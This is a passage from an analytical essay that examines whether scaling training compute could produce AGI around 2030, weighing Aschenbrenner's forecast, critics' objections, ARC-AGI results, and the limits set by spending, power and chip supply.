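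Another complaint is that benchmark trends can look smooth because of how they are plotted. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this when he says that seeing the trend is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph". But OpenAI showed that GPT-4's results on coding problems followed a steady curve across six orders of magnitude of compute. The premise that performance improves smoothly with compute holds for many tests, but each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

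### The school ladder

The scale from preschooler to high-school student is based on impressions rather than measurement. It correctly shows that the models improved, since GPT-2 could barely count to five and GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams. But a preschooler can do many things that GPT-4 could not, and the scaling laws don't imply that equal increases in compute correspond to equal numbers of school years. Aschenbrenner, who uses the comparison, calls it difficult and flawed.

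He jokes that AI is growing up three times as fast as a child, has just finished high school and will soon take the reader's job. If the first jump covered ages 4 to 17, the next would end at 30. The weak point in this comparison is that people between 17 and 30 learn much of what makes them useful by doing a job for years, and critics think present models lack that kind of learning.

Defenders can reply that progress has kept following the ladder since he wrote. In Patel's interview, Amodei describes three years of progress in the same terms, from a smart high-school student to a smart college student, then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work, with code further ahead. He says this went as he expected, give or take a year or two. He also calls the frontier uneven, which placing a model on a single rung cannot show.

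### Are the remaining faults removable?

The argument depends mostly on unhobbling. Without it, scaling by five more orders of magnitude would produce a very knowledgeable chatbot. Aschenbrenner wrote that the models of 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, could not go off and work on a project, and knew little about the person or company they were working for. He thought GPT-4 already had most of the necessary intelligence, and compared it to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes ago.

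There was good evidence that faults of this kind could be fixed. METR tested three versions of GPT-4 with the same pretraining on its set of tasks. The base model completed 5%, the released version 20%, and a version with better post-training and tools nearly 40%.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain from letting models think for longer. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amount to a few minutes of human thought, and a few million amount to months. He estimated the gain using a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking can replace about one order of magnitude of training. At that ratio, four more orders of magnitude of thinking might equal three of pretraining, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A single board game is weak evidence for the ratio, but he was right that longer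 thinking would help.

Any fault in a model can be described as something "unhobbling" will fix. If a critic names a missing ability, defenders can answer that the model already has it and only needs it unlocked, and nobody can show otherwise until the fix arrives or fails to. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that working for a month on one problem will need "a new kind of training", because almost nobody has written down a month of their own reasoning. That is a borderline case between an ordinary improvement and a new method under the rule suggested earlier. Defenders reply that the distinction doesn't matter much if laboratories keep finding new methods every year or two.

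### The distance to AGI

Even if all of this is right, the conclusion also depends on how far GPT-4 was from AGI. Aschenbrenner assumes that the distance is about the same as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He says another jump of that size would probably lead to models that outperform PhDs and the best experts. He does not measure the distance, and it is hard to see how anyone could. His range for the second jump also includes three orders of magnitude, which would be well short of even the lowest estimate of the first.

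He acknowledges that the error bars are large, that progress could stall if developers run out of text, and that models might remain expert chatbots. His fallback argument is that compute is growing so fast this decade that it will pass through a wide range of the amounts AGI might require.

His definition of AGI also changes within the chapter. He describes it as a system that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, as a coworker as smart as a PhD, and as a system that can automate basically all jobs that people could do remotely. These differ greatly in difficulty. He connects them by arguing that once AI systems can do AI research, millions of copies could solve whatever problems remain, perhaps compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The step from automating AI research to automating basically all remote jobs therefore depends on a separate claim about how much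 automated research can achieve.

### How the forecast has done so far

The forecast runs to the end of 2027, so about a year remains. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) compares his dated predictions with events up to May 2026 and finds that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were not.

His trend implies that training compute would grow about 15x in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and the estimated actual growth is 24x. But the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by mid-2025 seem to have used only a third to a half of the compute his trend required. For November 2026, the trend gives about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the power-based guess for a 2026 model.

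He estimated AI investment at $150 billion in 2024, doubling every year, which gives $300 billion for 2025. Four large US technology companies alone planned about $320 billion of capital spending for that year, though not all of it was for AI. Spending was still on track with his projection in 2026.

**Revenue.** Aschenbrenner's forecast was too optimistic. He extrapolated that a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, but the highest public estimates for any company were a little over $60 billion. At the doubling rate he assumed, that is about four months late, a small miss for an extrapolation he himself called naive. Amodei says Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, much faster than Aschenbrenner's rate.

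In mid-2024, the best score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, was about 60%, compared with roughly 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant field. Aschenbrenner expected models to saturate the benchmark within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives scores of 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Aschenbrenner also warned that models would soon saturate every existing benchmark and that this would not mean much, which seems fair.

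**Agents.** Within months of the essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then used reinforcement learning to raise one model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71% without further pretraining. Models now also operate software and do long programming tasks. Many of the faults he listed have therefore shrunk in the way he predicted. The clearest exception is long-term memory, which was still a critical deficit in GPT-5 on the human-based tests described earlier. He also expected that by the end of 2027 there would be AI remote workers that a company could onboard like new employees and leave alone for weeks, but nobody sells one yet.

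This is a strong record for a forecast made in 2024, although *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that anyone reading chip analysts and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of these predictions. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that profits if he is right. It is too early in 2026 to credit him, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke does, with correctly predicting that scaling would continue through the decade. More importantly, the successes concern inputs, test scores and particular faults. They make it more likely that the five orders of magnitude will arrive roughly on time, but they are much weaker evidence that five will be enough to reach AGI.

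### Which claim the argument supports

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect compute to work together with better data, better training and steadily improving algorithms, not alone. Aschenbrenner's broadest definition of AGI also relies on AI systems doing research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) offers some early evidence of such research, reporting one group's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. But Anthropic's spending on compute also rose steeply, so the faster pace doesn't show how much of the work the models did.

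A trillion-dollar run around 2030 would supply enough effective compute for AGI even if Aschenbrenner underestimated the requirement by a factor of 500. A run of 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, an increase of 4.2 orders of magnitude. That is slightly more than the increase in raw compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Seven years of algorithmic progress at the rate he uses would add another 3.5 orders of magnitude, for a total of 7.7, compared with the 5 that he thought could be enough. This margin would not help if AGI needs something that more effective compute cannot provide.

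## The case that present methods cannot reach AGI at any scale

Several well-known researchers think AGI needs something that more compute cannot provide, though they disagree about what it is. Their candidates include a model of the physical world, the ability to generalise from little experience, and a way to keep learning after training ends. Few of them think AGI is impossible, but they think someone has to invent part of it first.

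Many of these objections date from 2023 or earlier, when the leading models were trained mostly to imitate text. Some, but not all, are weaker now that models are also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Predicting text and understanding the world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that an intelligent system needs a world model, a component that lets it plan by predicting what will happen next and what would happen if it acted differently. A language model predicts words instead, and people leave most of what they know about the world out of their writing because readers already know it. LeCun often supports this with a rough estimate that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model.

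Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that a system that only reads text or watches video learns which things go together, but not how to make decisions. A system that acts can test and revise its ideas about cause and effect. He adds that a body is one way to get this ability, but not strictly the only way.

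That concession matters because reinforcement learning lets a model act rather than passively observe. For example, it can write a program, run it, see it crash and try again. Mackworth's argument is therefore strong against pretraining but much weaker against the training developers now do afterwards. LeCun's argument is also weaker if AGI means doing remote work, since most of that work happens on a screen. But it still has some force, because an engineer designing a bracket or an insurer judging damage from photographs needs a sense of how physical objects behave.

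LeCun also points out that young people learn to drive in about ten hours. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, discussed this example in November 2025 in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. He thinks evolution explains part of it, since human vision is so good that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people learn those well too. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period." If he is right, the models need a better way of learning in general, which more video would not supply.

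### Generalisation and reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples and badly on others. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a small network trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. A person would see that the rule is to copy the number. When Marcus gave the network 1111, it output 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. Training it on more even numbers would not have fixed the problem. He concluded that a mind needs symbols and variables to apply a rule to any input, and that networks without them will stay unreliable.

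Many researchers held a similar view in early 2025. Of those who answered the reasoning questions in AAAI's survey, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

A current model asked to copy binary numbers can write a one-line program that does it perfectly. The argument over scaling continues partly because both sides can fairly cite this example. Defenders of scaling can say that the problem has gone away, while Marcus can say that the program is a symbolic tool and that he recommended combining networks with such tools.

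LeCun has a separate argument about reliability. Suppose each token has a small chance e of taking an answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1%, the formula gives a 37% success rate for an answer of 1,000 tokens and almost zero for one of 10,000. Reasoning models often notice a wrong step and go back, and they now complete tasks that take far more than 10,000 tokens, so the argument has failed in this simple form.

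Sutskever's version of the argument is harder to dismiss. He told Patel that models do very well on difficult tests but make strange errors in use. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the user complains about the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first.

Sutskever suspects that reinforcement learning is partly to blame. Developers choose the training tasks, and those who want good test scores tend to choose tasks that resemble the tests. He compares the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks present models are a more extreme case of the first.

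Amodei expects the problem to shrink as companies add more kinds of task. Sutskever thinks adding tasks mostly produces the equivalent of a student who has crammed for more exams. He agrees that 100 times more scale would make a difference but doubts that it would transform everything. The trillion-dollar run would use about 700 times the compute of Grok 4, so his doubt applies to most of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude.

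Sutskever also doubts that the search for something better needs the largest clusters. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took at most 64 chips from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer won people over only as researchers tested it at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. That exchange bears on the claim that compute is enough because it speeds up research. A huge cluster helps researchers find out which of many ideas is good, though they may not need one to come up with the idea.

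### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, said in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy* in October 2025 that nobody would hire a model as an intern because it starts from scratch each time a user opens a new session. People build up a record of the day's events and then, he thinks, distil some of it into the brain during sleep. Language models have no such step, so their parameters stay as they were when training ended.

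Patel's figures in the same interview show why the two kinds of memory differ so much. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, it stores about 0.07 bits for each training token. For each token in a conversation, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. So the model has a detailed grasp of the document it is reading and only what Karpathy calls a "hazy recollection" of its training data.

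On the Llama 3 figures, holding a year of work in working memory would take about 3.5 terabytes for each copy of the model. This assumes an employee takes in 100 tokens a minute, or roughly 48,000 in an eight-hour day and 11 million in a year. Newer designs need less memory, and a model can write notes or summarise its history. But notes are a poor substitute for skill, just as reading a book is a poor way to learn an instrument.

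Patel asked Karpathy whether the ability to learn across many sessions might emerge if developers reward models for remembering, much as the ability to learn within a conversation emerged from pretraining. Karpathy was doubtful, because the model would still begin each session with nothing in its working memory. Neither offered evidence, and the question is open.

Karpathy also thinks reinforcement learning is a very wasteful way to learn. A model might try a mathematics problem a hundred times and get it right three times. The training software then makes every step of the three successful attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields only one piece of information. A person would review the solution and work out which parts were good.

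This complaint differs from the one about memory. Sutskever describes a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going, as a partial remedy. He thinks it would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that models could learn the same things more slowly without it. A developer with a trillion-dollar cluster can pay for the extra compute, but a larger training run doesn't help a model that, like the engineer described earlier, stops learning on the day it is released.

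### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

The only argument here that claims mathematical certainty comes from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues (2024). They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. The learner receives samples of situations together with what a person did in each, and must find a program no longer than K. With at least some non-negligible probability, the program must satisfy

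Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set that would count as human-like in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would count as human-like. To pass, a program only has to do better than chance by the margin ε, which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n, the size of the situation.

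Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast with n to be feasible in practice. Their proof relies on earlier work showing that another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable. That problem is to decide whether some short program fits the data perfectly or no such program beats guessing. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, since one could run the learner and check whether its program beat chance, so they conclude that no fast method exists.

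The dispute is about which data the proof covers. Learning is intractable in general because some data are like the output of a cipher, which a short program can produce but nobody without the key can learn to predict in a reasonable time. Human behaviour may be much more regular. According to *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how the situations and behaviours are distributed. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that real learning systems favour some patterns over others, which can make a particular problem easy.

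This criticism looks decisive. Without some restriction on the data, the same reasoning would seem to show that no program can learn to recognise handwritten digits, though programs have done so since the 1990s. The theorem also covers every method that learns from examples, so if it did apply to human behaviour, it would rule out both present methods and most of the alternatives that other critics hope for.

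### What researchers said in 2025

The usual evidence that experts reject scaling is a survey in the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The panel behind the report had similar doubts and, according to The Decoder, listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and understanding physical reality.

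The headline figure of 76% is probably a share of only the participants who were interested in AGI, although TechSpot presents it as the view of 475 AI researchers. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on, with about 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing embodied AI. About two-thirds of the full sample gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

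The survey's wording is a bigger problem, because a researcher who expects ordinary algorithmic progress to carry today's systems to AGI could reasonably say that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to do it. The survey also took place by spring 2025, only months after the first reasoning models came out, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether those counted as current. The survey is good evidence that academic researchers doubted compute alone would be enough, but it provides little evidence about the version of the claim that Amodei and Aschenbrenner defend.

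### The ARC-AGI tests

One test of the critics' case is unusually fair because a critic designed it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On this view, larger training runs mostly add skills rather than intelligence.

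The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure the ability to solve problems without having memorised the answers. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that changes one into the other, such as keeping only the largest shape and filling in its holes, and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old ones should be little help.

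The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In one game, the player crosses a maze with guards and moving patrols. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The foundation also counts actions, so a system that wins by trying everything scores worse than one that understands the game.

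| Test | Model and date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

Chollet's supporters can point to the top of the table. Four years of larger pretraining runs raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 0% to 5%. Within months, o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, reached 76%, although OpenAI had also trained that version on some of the test's public examples. On this test, at least, reasoning behaved like a new method under the rule suggested earlier, because no affordable amount of extra pretraining seemed likely to match that score.

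The rest of the table fits their argument much less well. Each new version of ARC-AGI was supposed to expose a lasting gap between people and machines, but the gap on ARC-AGI-2 lasted only a little over a year.

### Scale or method?

Astra's most widely quoted score is 99.9%, but it scored 62.7% in the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses features from the model's developer to keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

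The harness has a large effect on other models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the same two features had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The model was unchanged, so the improvement did not come from additional training compute. Some of the low scores earlier in the year evidently reflected poor memory between moves rather than a failure to understand the games.

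Memory between moves mattered more to Astra's score than the amount of reasoning. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort. With the developer's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including "none".

The harness cannot explain the remaining jump from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not separate the effect of scale from that of method. The timing suggests that compute alone was not responsible. If training compute kept to its trend of 5x a year, it little more than doubled between March and September 2026, while the best like-for-like score rose from 0.5% to 62.7%. A modest increase in compute could produce such a jump if there were a sharp threshold, and ARC Prize has observed something similar, in that frontier models generally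 play a game about as efficiently as a person once they understand how it works. Still, better training seems the more likely explanation for most of the gain.

Small models can also gain a lot from better methods. Tufa Labs used a small language model to win the first milestone contest for open-source entries on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, 2026). Its system represents the game's state as program variables, then writes and runs code to choose its actions.

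The ARC-AGI results are fairly good evidence that compute with continuing progress in methods gets past obstacles that critics thought were deep, but poor evidence that compute alone is enough. They also refute ARC Prize's prediction, made before ARC-AGI-3 launched, that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than people. With the developer's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

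Chollet's definition still allows critics to reply that the action count starts when the game does, so it omits everything Astra learned in training, which may include many similar games. People also bring years of experience and a long evolutionary history to the test, so it is hard to say whether they or Astra began with the greater advantage. But because Astra's play no longer shows any sign of inefficient learning, critics who want to show that it learns inefficiently now have to argue from its training.

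ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, where Astra still falls well short.

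### What counts as a present method

In 2023, critics of "present methods" meant models trained to predict text, with some adjustment to human preferences. Models in 2026 also learn by reinforcement on very large numbers of tasks, reason at length, run programs and manage their own notes. If the term covers only the 2023 methods, the critics were largely right, and almost nobody now argues otherwise.

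If "present methods" means any large neural network trained by gradually adjusting its parameters, the critics mostly use present methods themselves. LeCun's proposed world models are neural networks of this kind. Karpathy told Patel that he expected the field to still be training giant networks in much the same way in ten years, though with many details changed.

The definition that makes the dispute interesting lies between these and includes pretraining, reinforcement learning on tasks that somebody can score, and long reasoning, all in a model whose parameters stay fixed once it is in use. A trillion-dollar run planned today would be of this type. Sutskever told Patel that when people find a quite different way to train models, it becomes ambiguous whether they are scaling or just using their resources. Defenders of scaling shouldn't get credit for every future invention that runs on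 a large computer. Critics should say in advance which inventions would prove them right, because otherwise they can claim each success as the new method they had asked for.

### Which objections still stand

Karpathy's change of mind shows how quickly a practical objection can become outdated. In October 2025 he had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a simple chatbot from start to finish. He told Patel that coding agents had been little help. They kept trying to put back a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own, and he concluded that models were poor at writing code unlike anything written before. This was one reason he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research.

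Fortune (2026) reported that by December Karpathy was leaving 80% of his code to agents, and that in March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line since. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", as The Decoder reported. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes many other experts who changed their minds at about the same time. Newer models of the same general kind came out between Karpathy's two opinions, but there was no publicly known change of paradigm. He had already called the remaining problems "tractable" in October, so his mistake was mostly about how quickly they would be solved.

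The objection about unfamiliar problems has weakened in mathematics too. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades, so the answer couldn't have been in the training data. But a proof doesn't settle Sutskever's doubt, which is about judgement in areas without a clear score, because a computer can often check mathematical work. Karpathy, quoted by The Decoder, says agents still need direction, judgement, taste and oversight from people.

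The strongest remaining objection is that models don't learn on the job. Astra's results weaken it in one respect by showing how much a model can do over a long game when it keeps its own reasoning. But a game lasts hours at most, far less than the years over which an employee improves. Better notes and longer working memory might close that gap, and would count as ordinary progress. Closing it might instead require a new method that lets a model safely change its own parameters while in use. A larger training run does not by itself provide either of these.

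Researchers at the leading companies also consider the question open. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written almost entirely by Google DeepMind researchers, says the pace of the past decade might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that progress under the current paradigm may equally reach its natural limits by then, about when the first trillion-dollar cluster would be ready.

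## The case that spending stops growing before AGI arrives

Developers have increased training compute 5x a year mostly by spending more, and nobody can multiply a budget severalfold every year for long. People who hold the third position expect this growth in spending to end before AGI arrives.

### What happens when budgets stop rising

If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. When compute grows by a factor g each year, a tenfold increase takes

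ln 10 / ln g years.

Training compute has recently grown 5x a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. If spending stopped growing and compute grew only with chip performance per dollar, which has recently improved 1.49x a year, a tenfold increase would take 5.8 years, about four times as long.

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov based a forecast on this difference. He compared the largest training systems at two-year intervals and extended the trend to 2028.

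| Year | Training system | Cost | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | not given | about 7,000 |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 100,000 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | about 1.1 million |
| 2028 | projection | $140 billion | about 15 million |

Computing power in this series grows 3.55x a year and its cost grows 2.35x. Nesov called a $140 billion system in 2028 "borderline plausible". He thinks the next step, a $770 billion system by 2030, probably can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, growth in compute would slow to 1.4x a year, the rate he expects from cheaper chips. Compute would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050, or 19 years if compute grew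 1.49x a year.

Even if spending stopped growing, a developer could reach the compute of a trillion-dollar run well before 2050, because that doesn't require another 2,000-fold increase. Nesov's 2028 system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the trillion-dollar run would use about seven times as much. If a developer's cluster budget stayed at $140 billion and its compute grew 1.4x a year, it would reach that amount in just under six years, around 2034. So on Nesov's figures, a spending plateau delays reaching it by about four years. The delay would be much longer if AGI needs several orders of magnitude more compute than the trillion-dollar run, since each tenfold increase would take nearly seven years.

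If budgets stayed flat but algorithmic progress continued at 3x a year, effective compute would still grow about 4.5x a year, compared with 15x today. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably slow as well. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years.

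Another commenter thought Nesov had overstated the slowdown. He expected chip production to keep growing about 1.3x a year and chip performance about 1.2x, for a combined 1.56x. This was partly because he thought chipmakers would have to accept lower profits once investment slowed. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov replied that chipmakers' avoidable profit is at most about 60% of a system's cost, so eliminating it would save fewer than three of the 22 years.

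The weaker part of the forecast is its condition. In 2025, Nesov had reason to doubt that AI would succeed commercially in time, because reinforcement learning might only be bringing out abilities that models already had from pretraining. He cited tests in which the original model, given somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts at each problem, overtook the version trained with reinforcement learning. Progress on unfamiliar games since then makes this limit look less likely, although it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

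### Electric power

A 2024 Epoch AI study, still a useful baseline for the physical limits, estimated that the largest training run technically possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The trillion-dollar run, at 3.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is nearly twice that but falls inside most of the study's ranges.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
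| Power across linked US sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data links between sites | 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ |
| Communication delays inside a cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would do 4 times as much computation per watt, 8-bit training would double that, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. The trillion-dollar cluster would draw more, about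 26 gigawatts at today's prices, partly because the estimate for its run assumes 16-bit training and only 100 days.

So far, developers have found power faster than the study forecast. Its central forecast gave all US AI data centres about 30 gigawatts by 2030, of which one developer might use 8 for a single run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that forecast is right, OpenAI alone will have at least a third of the power the study forecast for the whole US industry in 2030. Single sites are also growing faster than forecast. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 gigawatts, the top of the study's range for a single site in 2030, in autumn 2028.

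The grid could still slow this down. The 2024 study reported that US transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and that new power plants wait an average of five years for a connection. Electrical transformers can take two years to arrive. Building gas or solar plants next to the data centre avoids some of the wait, since either can take less than two years. The United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, so powering one trillion-dollar cluster would take about a year of building at that pace. The study also estimated that by 2030 the power for a run, including new plants, would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too.

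### Chips and the links between them

More money does less to increase the supply of chips, because a few suppliers make the critical parts and new factories take years to build. In 2024, the main shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and in advanced packaging, which joins the two. The processors themselves were less of a problem. AI chips took up only about 5% of the capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, had for that type of chip. Epoch AI expected production to grow between 30% and 100% a year. In its median case, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, the same number as in the trillion-dollar cluster. Its estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million.

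Supply has grown quickly since then, but demand has grown faster. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, when cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents. Yet Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% during the year. Memory now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That share may have risen partly because chips carry more memory, but together with the higher rents, the increase suggests that supply is still tight.

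The spare capacity in chip factories won't last either. A commenter on Nesov's essay expected it to run out around 2028. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so one that will supply a cluster in 2030 has to be under way already. I don't expect even a very large budget in 2028 to increase the 2030 chip supply much.

Linking several sites for one run is an easier problem. Usually, each site processes part of a batch of text, and then the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters. Epoch AI imagined data centres spread around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds because of the speed of light in glass, which still allows about 240 million exchanges in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

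The amount of data is a bigger constraint than the distance. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one top-end 2024 network switch would need about five seconds for each exchange, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install more switches and fibre, and the study projected that they would reach 80 to 400 times that capacity by 2030. The trillion-dollar run is near the bottom of the resulting range, so it would need a lot of new network capacity, but this would cost a small fraction of what the chips cost.

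Communication delays within the cluster also limit the size of a training run, but only at a larger scale. A model's layers have to run in sequence, and each transfer between chips takes a few millionths of a second. Epoch AI estimates that this limit is around ten times the size of the trillion-dollar run, or more.

### Waiting to see whether it worked

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that scaling would slow even if no resource ran out. Investors don't know what a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so they prefer to pay for perhaps ten times more, see what it earns, and then decide again. Each of these steps takes longer than the last:

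| Compute investment | Main task | Time before use |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about six months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

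Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. OpenAI's stock of computing equipment was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2x a year, a rate that would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times moved the date to around 2035.

Growth has sped up since then. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year. Waiting times also look shorter at Meta's Hyperion site. The 2025 analysis expected the site to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but the computing capacity that Epoch AI now expects there by January 2028 would take more than 2 gigawatts at current efficiency. Large sites also open one building at a time, so a developer can start earning from the first while the last is still under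 construction.

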